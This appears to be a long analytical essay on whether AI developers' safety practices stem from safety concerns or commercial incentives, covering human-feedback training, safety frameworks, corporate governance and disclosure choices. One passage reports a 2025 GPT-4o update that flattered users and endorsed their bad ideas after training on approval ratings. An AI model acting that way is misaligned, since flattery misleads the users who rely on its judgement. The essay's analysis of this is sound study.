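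For AI companies, Elster's demand for a mechanism seems the safer rule in practice, because there are too few cases for a correlation to replace one. Cohen's naturalists could draw on thousands of species, while only a dozen or so companies have published safety frameworks, and those companies watch each other closely.

Economists sometimes assume that competition removes unprofitable firms, so the survivors behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers want. Ylikoski, discussing Debra Satz and John Ferejohn's version of this argument, accepts that it can work where selection is strong, but notes that it explains general features of an economy and not the conduct of any particular firm. Selection among leading AI developers has been weak so far. Investors have kept several of them going through heavy losses, and it is hard to name one that failed because it had too few or too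 many safeguards. If a safety practice survives at these companies because of its commercial effects, that is probably because managers notice those effects.

### When both explanations are true

Risjord (1999), in *No Strings Attached*, argues that explaining a practice by its function only appears to conflict with explaining it by people's reasons. For example, showing that a safety measure serves the company's interests need not show that staff were wrong to think they were protecting the public. Risjord treats an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Two explanations conflict if their questions rest on incompatible assumptions or call for incompatible kinds of answer. An explanation by reasons and an explanation by function can avoid both kinds of conflict, even when they address the same practice and contrast it with the same alternative.

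A company may test its models before release because its staff want to find dangerous abilities before the public does. It may also test them because doing so retains corporate customers, whose payments fund the testing department. Both explanations can be true, and the second may depend on the first, since customers might not trust reports from testers who weren't trying to find problems.

The two explanations conflict when someone adds that one of the causes makes no difference. A critic might say that the company would go on testing exactly as before if its staff stopped caring, while a defender might say that it would go on testing if customers stopped paying. Both are substantial predictions, and evidence that testing is good for business doesn't by itself support either one.

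### An example: training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety technique that came to be used for more than its original purpose. After its first training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To change that, a developer has people choose the better answer in pairs of the model's answers. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices and adjusts the first so that its answers score well with the second.

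Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind laid out the modern version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments of short video clips. Several of the researchers worked on safety, and OpenAI's announcement presented the method as a step towards safe AI, because people often specify goals badly and a system that pursues such a goal can behave dangerously. Safety was not the only motive, since the paper also recommended the method as a practical way to train systems on tasks whose goals nobody knows how to write down.

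Five years later, the same technique made language models easier to sell. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI made models of this kind the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and used the technique for ChatGPT, launched that November. Other developers of assistants adopted it too.

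To apply Elster's conditions, let X be training on human feedback, Y the usability of the resulting assistants, and Z the companies that sell them. The first condition holds because the training makes assistants more usable. OpenAI's comparison is good evidence of this, since raters preferred the smaller model even though it had less than a hundredth of the parameters. The second condition holds because people pay these companies for assistants that do what they ask.

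Whether the third condition holds depends on the date. The researchers of 2017 were working on simulated robots and video games, and commercial chatbots were at most a distant prospect. By 2022 the people applying the method wanted usable assistants and said so. After that, the fourth condition fails outright, because every company knows what the training does for its product. On Elster's strict definition, then, the persistence of human feedback calls for an intentional explanation, but it fits Jackson's intermediate case better. People developed the technique partly for one purpose, saw that it served another, and kept it for that reason.

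The loop required by the fifth condition can be traced. The training makes the assistant more useful, more people use it and pay for it, managers see the usage figures, and they set aside money to train the next model in the same way. The loop runs through managers' decisions, so it satisfies Elster's demand for a mechanism at the level of individual choice. Ylikoski's advice to compare a practice with its actual alternatives helps identify which part of the practice has lasted. In late 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model, guided by written principles, replaced the human judges for part of the work, and developers have since used a variety of such substitutes. Training on preferences has lasted, but developers have kept human judges only where they were worth the cost.

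Usability and safety sometimes conflict, and these cases show which effect the feedback loop selects for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check. A process that rewards approval will favour flattery unless someone intervenes, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety researcher would want. The withdrawal doesn't clearly show a safety motive, because users were mocking the update in public and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to remove it.

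So the reasons human feedback was developed differ, at least in emphasis, from the reasons it is still used. Critics who call it a mere product feature have the history wrong, but a company is also wrong to cite its continued use of human feedback as proof of its commitment to safety, since it would almost certainly use the technique even without that commitment.

### Imitation and legitimacy

Firms also get feedback from people other than their customers. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the people and institutions around them regard those structures as the proper way to operate. A firm with the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money, staff and protection from criticism, whether or not the procedures improve its work. Meyer and Rowan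 called the shared beliefs behind such structures myths, meaning that people take them for granted, though they may be true.

Following the expected procedures exactly may get in the way of the work, so organisations often separate the two, which is called decoupling. The formal policy satisfies outsiders, the staff do the job as it seems to require, and everyone avoids looking too closely. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In the first, a company has a policy but doesn't follow it, as when a developer skips the tests it has announced. In the second, a company follows its policy faithfully but doesn't get the intended result, as when a developer, perhaps in perfect sincerity, runs every test but the tests can't detect the danger.

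Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become so similar. They named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because copying a respected rival is reasonable when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professionals who have the same training and bring the same standards to each employer.

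In Elster's terms, the practice is the policy, and its function is the legitimacy it brings. The fifth condition is met only if somebody would withdraw money, talent or tolerance from a company that lacked the policy. A claim that a safety policy is "just for legitimacy" is incomplete unless the person making it identifies who would do so.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are a fair test of these ideas because their dates are public. The idea of a safety framework took shape in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, promoted it that September, the same month Anthropic published the first framework. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such frameworks.

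| Date | New frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Rest of 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 12 |

A shared deadline caused the jump at the end. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the last seven frameworks appeared within weeks of that deadline. If each company had acted on its own assessment of danger, the publication dates would more likely have depended on what its models could do. Meta and Amazon would probably not have reached the relevant point in the same month as Cohere, a much smaller developer that sells mainly to businesses. The timing is therefore good evidence that outside expectations determined when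 these companies published. It is weaker evidence about why they made the promise, since a company that cares about a danger may also welcome a common deadline.

Imitation can't explain how a practice begins, so we need evidence about the companies themselves to know why the earliest adopters acted. Anthropic had no earlier framework to copy, and OpenAI had only one. Both also faced outside pressure, as they had joined a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023.

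The contents are also alike. Most frameworks name abilities that would make a model dangerous, describe tests for them, and list safeguards that the company will add when a model shows those abilities. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this likeness if companies copied one another and if staff moved between laboratories and consulted the same outside experts. But companies facing the same problem could also have reached similar answers separately, as bats and birds both evolved wings. Kincaid's question about where a practice turns up helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. When METR counted, several of the companies that signed at Seoul had published no framework, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. Those companies could evidently do without whatever legitimacy a framework brought, at least for a while.

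The conduct of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks more like decoupling. It published its draft on time for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI published a finished framework in August. Meyer and Rowan would predict that a company that mainly wanted to be seen to comply would publish an incomplete document in time for the summit and then miss a deadline that hardly anyone was watching. But one would also expect this of a young company with a small policy staff.

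The feedback has since grown stronger. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having a framework, and a Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Frameworks may now persist because the law requires them, whatever first led companies to write them. But the law leaves much of the content to the developer. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its framework's pledge to pause development but still had a framework. The survival of a document under the same title is therefore poor evidence that its demanding parts have survived.

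### Scoring companies against their promises

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how far companies live up to such documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting what they can do. Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers wrote detailed scoring criteria for each commitment and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

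OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks instead, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Among other gaps, nearly all the frameworks failed to state numerically how much risk the company would tolerate.

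Wang and colleagues scored disclosure, so these figures don't measure hypocrisy or show that the company at 8% cares least. A company that says nothing about how it guards its weights gets zero, whether its protection is strong or nonexistent. Security is the area where companies have the best excuse for silence, because describing their defences can help an attacker, although they could still confirm that an outside auditor had inspected those defences.

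Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so their figures can't measure the gap between policy and practice. A company might ignore an excellent framework, or take great care despite having a vague one. The scores do show how far the written policies fall short of those in older industries with decades of accidents behind them. No company could have scored above 52% by copying its rivals, so part of the shortfall is due to the state of the field rather than any one developer's attitude.

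Some of the promises are also vague enough that a company can break them on one reading and keep them on another. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but published its safety documentation only some weeks later. Critics said Google had broken its commitment to report on significant public releases. Google answered that the release was experimental. Either a sincere or an evasive company could make that argument, and the wording of the commitment does not settle which reading is right.

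Low scores would be stronger evidence of insincerity if a company did well on measures that are cheap and visible, such as blog posts and membership of industry bodies, but badly on those that are expensive and hard for outsiders to check. A company that only wants to look responsible should show this pattern, and the very low scores on weight security fit it. But a score based on disclosure would produce the same pattern for honest companies, because it counts only what outsiders can see. To tell the two apart, someone would have to inspect the security itself or watch what companies do after a low score. Companies that had merely neglected to report their security could raise their scores within weeks at little cost, while those without it would have to build it first.

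## Whose reasons count as the company's

An inspector could establish how well a company protects its models without learning why it does so. Asking why is easier if we treat the company as a single decision-maker, but directors, executives and staff often back the same measure for different reasons. It then isn't obvious which of those reasons, if any, count as the company's.

### Three directors and one delay

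Suppose the three directors on a developer's board must decide whether to delay a new model by three months. Moss fears that criminals will misuse it. Lowe fears lawsuits. Serra thinks the company has too few servers to meet demand. None of them is persuaded by the other two's worries, but all three agree that one good reason would be enough to justify the delay.

| Director | Does misuse justify a delay? | Do lawsuits? | Does the server shortage? | Should the company delay? |
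|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lowe | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serra | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | Yes, 3–0 |

All three directors agree that the company should delay if and only if at least one of the three worries (misuse, lawsuits and the server shortage) justifies a delay. Each director's answers are consistent with this rule, but the majority's answers are not, because most directors say the company should delay while, for each worry, most say it doesn't justify a delay.

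The outcome depends on what the chair asks. If she asks only about the delay, the board approves it unanimously, though no single reason for it has a majority. If she asks about each of the three worries and lets the answers decide, the company releases the model on time, even though every director wanted to delay it.

An outsider can still produce a majority motive by grouping the directors' reasons. A critic groups the concern about lawsuits with the one about servers and reports that the board voted two to one to protect the business, while the company's press office groups lawsuits with misuse and reports that the board was mainly worried about the risks of release. Both counts are correct, so whether a decision counts as "mostly commercial" depends on how someone groups the reasons as well as on the reasons themselves.

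The board might instead vote on which reason to announce. Suppose Moss ranks them misuse, lawsuits, servers; Lowe ranks them lawsuits, misuse, servers; and Serra ranks them servers, misuse, lawsuits. Misuse then beats each of the others by two to one, and the company announces a safety motive that moved only one of the three directors, though nobody has lied about the vote. But if Lowe swaps his last two choices, misuse beats lawsuits, lawsuits beat servers and servers beat misuse. The chair can then get any reason she likes by having the board vote on the other two first, then on hers against the winner.

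### Sceptics and defenders of corporate intention

If majorities can cycle in this way, the law that passes depends partly on who controls the order of voting. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle concluded from this in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, that it is a mistake to credit the US Congress as a whole with an intention. This view is common among lawyers. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, calls it intent scepticism and finds it in schools of legal thought that otherwise disagree about how to read statutes.

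Elster's scepticism was more general. He held that only individuals have beliefs and desires, so an explanation of what a group does must refer to what its members wanted and believed. On this view, the full explanation of the delay is that Moss voted for it because of misuse, Lowe because of lawsuits and Serra because of servers, and there is no further fact about what the board wanted.

For a single vote by three people, that list is probably the best explanation anyone could give. But companies delegate in a way that legislatures don't, and Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, thinks this difference is decisive. He agrees that legislative intent is a fiction, but he thinks the cause is Congress's lack of a corporation's structure of delegation, not a problem with adding up members' intentions. A company's directors appoint executives, who assign work to staff, and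 everyone involved accepts that certain people will make plans on the company's behalf. The legal scholar Victoria Nourse is less sceptical about legislatures. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, she argues that groups clearly make decisions, and that we should look for a decision's meaning in its context and not in "imagined minds".

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French based a theory of corporate intention on delegation. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: a chart of who has authority over what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, including its procedures and basic policies. When an act follows the procedures and carries out established policy, French says the company did it for corporate reasons. Like Davidson, he took a reason to be a desire paired with a belief, but here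 both belong to the company. In his example, three executives decide whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. Each may also have private reasons, but French doesn't count those as the corporation's.

Under French's theory, the imaginary board has a motive if the company has the right policy. Suppose the policy requires a delay whenever a model fails its misuse tests, and this model failed. The company then delayed because of misuse, whatever Lowe and Serra were thinking. Critics such as John Danley object that a company's official structure often fails to match how people there really decide. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann 2006) accordingly treats informal decisions separately from formal ones. The objection is serious for safety policies because companies sometimes write them for an outside audience, so a strict reading of French's theory could credit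 a company with a motive that nobody there has.

Christian List and Philip Pettit rely less on paperwork. In *Group Agency* (2011) they count a group as an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and uses those views to pursue its goals with reasonable consistency. They had earlier proved a theorem about votes like the one in the table. When the questions are logically connected, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual opinions, count members equally, settle every question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always give complete and consistent results. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. Its attitudes still come from its members' attitudes, but they can't be found by counting members' opinions on each question.

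This matters to the three directors once they have to decide when the delay should end. Suppose they settle on preventing misuse as the reason for it, and tell the staff to release the model once it passes certain tests. The new servers arrive early and the lawyers are satisfied, but the company keeps waiting for the tests and repairs the safeguards that fail. Its conduct now has the marks Bratman gives for an intention to prevent misuse, although only Moss ever cared about misuse. Elster's list still correctly explains why the board approved the delay, while List and Pettit's account describes what the company pursued afterwards. An observer can use both without deciding whether a company has anything like a mind.

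### Proposing, approving, carrying out and keeping

Different people may propose a measure, approve it, carry it out and later decide to keep it. An explanation of a particular point should cite the reasons of the people who could have decided that point differently.

- Those who proposed the measure explain why it was an option at all. Their reasons explain its adoption only if the people who approved it shared those reasons or deferred to the proposers.
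- Those who approved it explain why the company adopted it.
- Those who carry it out explain its working details, such as how strict the tests are and which failures the staff overlook.
- Those who could end it explain why it continues, provided that they have considered ending it or would if its benefits disappeared.

Suppose a researcher proposes tests for dangerous abilities because she fears them, the chief executive approves the tests to reassure customers, and a later chief executive keeps them because the law requires it. Someone who cites only the researcher's reason makes the company look more principled than it was, but the executives' reasons alone don't explain why the tests cover dangers that no customer asked about.

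Formal authority is only a first guide to who could have decided otherwise. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 because it had concluded that he was not "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back within days, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors' reasons explain the dismissal, but any explanation of its reversal has to include the employees and investors who had no vote on the board.

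### OpenAI's divisions from 2017 to 2020

In July 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was working at OpenAI and described his work on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He worried about an arms race and hoped that organisations developing AI could be brought to cooperate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the interview, which records what Amodei was saying before he had a company of his own to promote.

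That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In an early slide presentation to executives, Hedley outlined how the company might avert a "catastrophic" race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. The slides were also written at the time, but this description of them comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article that Alexander quotes.

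The reported reply is Hedley's recollection. He told the magazine that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, couldn't see how the plan would help the company beat its competitors, and kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley was describing the reception of his own proposal about nine years later, and may have condensed several conversations into one line. Even if he remembers it exactly, an executive who asks what a plan would do for the company may also care about the danger the plan addresses.

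Hedley's slides are good evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted a coalition and that the executives heard the case for it, but they are hardly evidence that the company wanted one. Hedley's proposal needed the executives' approval, and no coalition of that kind followed. Explaining why requires knowing the executives' reasons. Hedley's memory is a poor guide to those, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public some internal documents from those years.

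A related idea did become policy. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Amodei wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. On French's account, the promise would be a corporate intention because the company adopted it as policy. On Elster's, it records what Amodei and the people who approved the text wanted in 2018. The difference begins to matter at the end of 2020, when Amodei left OpenAI, which kept the charter. Anyone who cites the charter to explain OpenAI's later conduct has to show that the remaining leaders still acted on it.

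Alexander describes these years as a struggle between Amodei's pro-safety faction and Brockman's pro-business faction, which usually won. This is his interpretation, in an essay defending the sincerity of AI leaders who warn of danger. The decision to build GPT-3 does not fit it well. According to Karen Hao's book, Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while other researchers favoured a more gradual approach. Ilya Sutskever, who led research, wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

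Like the invented board, the four leaders had agreed on an action but not on a reason. A critic can say that OpenAI built GPT-3 for prestige, and a defender can say it did so to gain time for safety work. Each can name a leader whose reasons fit the claim. Hao reconstructed those reasons later, though some contemporary evidence supports her account of Amodei's. He told her in 2019 that his team wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

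The evidence on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI also includes both a statement from the time and a later recollection. OpenAI wrote in December 2020 that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, but companies word farewells carefully. In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that objections to commercial products or to the Microsoft deal were not why he left, and that the disagreement was about how to go about such things. He was by then the head of a competitor. Whatever the founders' reasons, their departures changed who could propose and approve measures at OpenAI, so evidence about Amodei's motives does little to explain OpenAI's decisions after 2020, though it helps a good deal in explaining Anthropic's.

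### Who can decide otherwise at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its unusual voting rules specify who can overrule whom. The description below combines details from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

| Holder | Class of share | What the holder can decide |
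|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | F (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Election and removal of the other four directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Limited matters only |
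| Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the company's board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Their views explain who supervises Anthropic's managers, but would explain a decision to delay a model only if the trustees had pressed for it or had picked directors they expected to insist on it. For most such decisions, it is better to cite the executives who made them, and the directors if the matter reached the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the head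 of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also concludes that the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, the founders' motives matter more in a serious conflict than the trust's four out of seven seats suggest.

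The founders have one vote each in Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Four founders who agree can therefore win a general vote against the other three and every outside shareholder, possibly for four different reasons. If no majority forms, for instance because one founder abstains and the other six split evenly, the share follows the public's votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If the public then split 70 to 30, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way, and an explanation of the result would have to cite the investors' reasons.

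Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* broke the news of the plan, some weeks before the listing. The Class F share therefore can't explain anything the company did before then. For example, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could direct its computing power towards its research and safety priorities (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the passage). The founders' reasons presumably counted for a lot in that choice because they ran the company. The share instead affects whether the choice lasts, since it makes it much harder for disappointed investors to elect directors who would reverse it.

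A company protected from shareholders' votes can still face commercial pressure. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It can't pay those bills without customers or new capital. If the company weakens a safeguard, critics won't be able to blame outside investors' votes, but the founders might have weakened it themselves to pay for computing.

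On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). As chief executive he can order a delay, so his intentions are more informative than anyone else's at the company. But he has only one of seven votes in Founder LLC and one of seven board seats. If a long delay became expensive enough for the board to intervene, it would continue only if at least three other directors also had reasons to support it.

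## Mixed motives and the test of what would have happened otherwise

A single director may back a delay for two reasons at once, because she fears misuse and because the company is short of servers. One way to find out how much each reason mattered is to imagine the decision without it, which is called a but-for test. For a safety measure that is also good for business, the test consists of two questions:

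- Would the company have adopted the measure if it had expected no commercial benefit?
- Would the company have adopted it if it had expected no safety benefit?

The questions are about expected benefits because a benefit nobody foresaw can't have been a motive. Every measure a company adopted falls into one of four combinations.

| Without the commercial benefit | Without the safety benefit | Combination | Is safety only a side effect? |
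|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Not adopted | Safety decisive | No |
| Not adopted | Adopted | Commerce decisive | Yes |
| Not adopted | Not adopted | Both needed | No |
| Adopted | Adopted | Either enough | The answers don't settle it |

If commercial reasons were decisive, the safety benefit was a side effect, even if everyone at the company was glad of it. If both commercial and safety reasons were needed, critics who call the measure commercial and defenders who call it principled each leave out half of the explanation. If either reason would have been enough on its own, the decision was overdetermined.

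A company can move between these combinations as the cost of a safeguard changes, even if it cares no more or less about safety. Suppose a board would pay up to $8 million to prevent the harm that a delay prevents, and expects the delay to bring in $6 million from customers who value caution. If the delay costs $10 million, the board needs both reasons to approve it. If it costs $7 million, safety alone is enough but the expected revenue alone is not. If it costs $5 million, either reason is enough. The table therefore describes what a reason contributed to one decision.

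### How employment law handles mixed motives

American courts have long used this test, because employers often have both lawful and unlawful reasons for getting rid of someone. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle. When he asked why, the board cited two incidents. He had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and the courts treated that disclosure as constitutionally protected speech. He had also made obscene gestures at two students.

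The Supreme Court divided the burden of proof. Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor in the board's decision to let him go. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision even without the speech. Without that defense, the Court reasoned, a teacher could end up better off by speaking out than by staying silent. The board won when the case went back to the lower courts.

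*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) applied a similar rule to sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. Some partners objected to her harshness with staff, but one advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. No opinion won a majority, but six justices thought that once Hopkins had shown her sex played a real part in the decision, the firm had to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. The firm failed to prove this, and a court later ordered it to make her a partner.

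A reason is a but-for cause if the decision would have been different without it. This is harder to establish than that the reason was a motivating factor. If a decision had two reasons and both were needed, each is a but-for cause. If either would have been enough alone, neither is a but-for cause, although both may have been motivating factors. Four justices in *Price Waterhouse* illustrated the problem with two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone. Under a strict but-for test, neither force caused the movement.

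Congress changed the rule in 1991 for discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employee now establishes a violation by proving that the characteristic was a motivating factor in the employer's decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway does not have to pay damages but is still found to have broken the law. For age discrimination, the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that the employee must prove but-for causation and that the burden of proof never shifts to the employer. The same facts can therefore lead to different verdicts, depending on which side has the burden of proof and what it must prove.

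Arguments about AI companies have no agreed burden of proof, and each side tends to assign it to the other. The *Mt. Healthy* sequence is a sensible one to borrow. A critic should first produce evidence that commercial motives played a part in the decision, such as the company's own admission, and not just that the company profited. If the company replies that it would have done the same anyway, it should have to support that, because it has the minutes and the emails. A critic who says a company would have adopted a safeguard for the money alone is also making a but-for claim, and needs evidence too. The analogy has limits, since the law places burdens on employers partly to deter discrimination, whereas there is nothing wrong with making money from a safe product.

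### Motives on standby

A more basic objection from philosophers is that a motive can pass the but-for test without having influenced anyone. Suppose a company delays a model because it has too few servers. Its chief scientist thinks the model is dangerous and would have blocked the launch, but the operations team postpones it before she needs to say anything. Safety passes the test because the company would have delayed the model even without the server shortage, but her worry played no part in the decision. The shortage caused the delay, yet it fails the test because the delay would have happened without it.

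The best-known discussion of this problem concerns a shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant denied that such conduct has moral worth. In a 1979 article, Richard Henson asked about a shopkeeper who is also honest on principle. Henson suggested that, on one reading of Kant, the act has moral worth if the sense of duty was present and would have been enough on its own to produce it, regardless of other motives. Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that this condition is too weak, because a sense of duty that is strong enough when it aligns with self-interest might still give way when the two conflict.

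The same four justices anticipated the standby problem in *Price Waterhouse*, writing that an employer can't defend a decision with a legitimate reason, even a sufficient one, if that reason did not motivate the employer at the time. To apply that rule to a company, an observer needs evidence of who proposed the delay, what they had been discussing beforehand, and whether the scientist's concern had already reached them.

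Whether a standby motive matters depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The scientist's motive doesn't belong in a history of why the company delayed, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the company will delay again once it has plenty of servers, provided that she is still there and can still block a launch. Herman's point also applies here, because next time the company may have customers waiting, and the scientist's veto would then have to overcome a commercial motive.

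### Comparison in place of the missing counterfactual

Nobody can rerun a decision with one reason removed. Employees who sue face the same problem, and they often point to colleagues who behaved similarly but whom the employer treated differently, known as comparators. A comparable test for an AI developer is whether a safety measure varies with the hazard or with the company's commercial exposure.

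The comparison can be between products, rivals or dates. A company worried about misuse should apply a safeguard to a dangerous product even if no competitor wants to copy it, and shouldn't need the safeguard for a harmless product that competitors do want to copy. Rivals with equally dangerous models but different sources of income should behave alike if they adopted the measure because of the danger. If a company relaxes a measure just after a competitor's launch, when its own model is no less dangerous than before, the reason is more likely to be commercial.

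The two motives are hard to tell apart mainly because hazard and commercial value usually rise together. A developer's most capable model tends to be both its most dangerous and its most valuable, so a rule that restricts only that model fits either motive. Comparisons between rivals have a further weakness, because two companies may sincerely disagree about how dangerous the same technology is. The useful cases are those where hazard and commercial value don't rise together.

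### GPT-4's undisclosed details

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons, in a single sentence. OpenAI had published many of these details for GPT-3 in 2020.

That sentence shows that competition was one motive, since OpenAI volunteered it. In an interview with The Verge that week, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. His ranking deserves more weight than most stated reasons because he gave it at the time of the release and it was less flattering to OpenAI than ranking safety first.

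The choice of what to withhold also fits the commercial explanation. Knowing which hardware OpenAI used would help a well-funded laboratory plan its own model, but would be of little use to a criminal who couldn't afford to train one that large. Meanwhile, OpenAI published a long system card with the report, including examples of dangerous answers from early versions of GPT-4. The safety argument is stronger if the feared harm is a race between laboratories, since details that help competitors would speed it up. But in that case, both motives would lead OpenAI to withhold the details from the same people. OpenAI may also have had a third motive for withholding details of its training data, because they can help copyright owners sue.

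Other companies' practice somewhat supports the commercial explanation. Google, which sells access to its models, withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months later. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, disclosed the size of Llama 2 that July. A year later it published the size, architecture and training compute of Llama 3.1, whose largest version it considered competitive with GPT-4. However, Meta's leading researchers thought the dangers were exaggerated, so their beliefs could explain the difference as well as the company's business model does.

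OpenAI would probably have withheld the details of GPT-4 even if it had had no safety reason to. It is less clear that it would have done so without the competitive reason, since Sutskever ranked competition above safety. The competitive reason was therefore probably decisive, and any safety benefit was mostly a side effect, though staff such as Sutskever may have been ready to act on safety if the competitive reason had been absent.

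### o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Customers saw only a summary of it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, that it chose this after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

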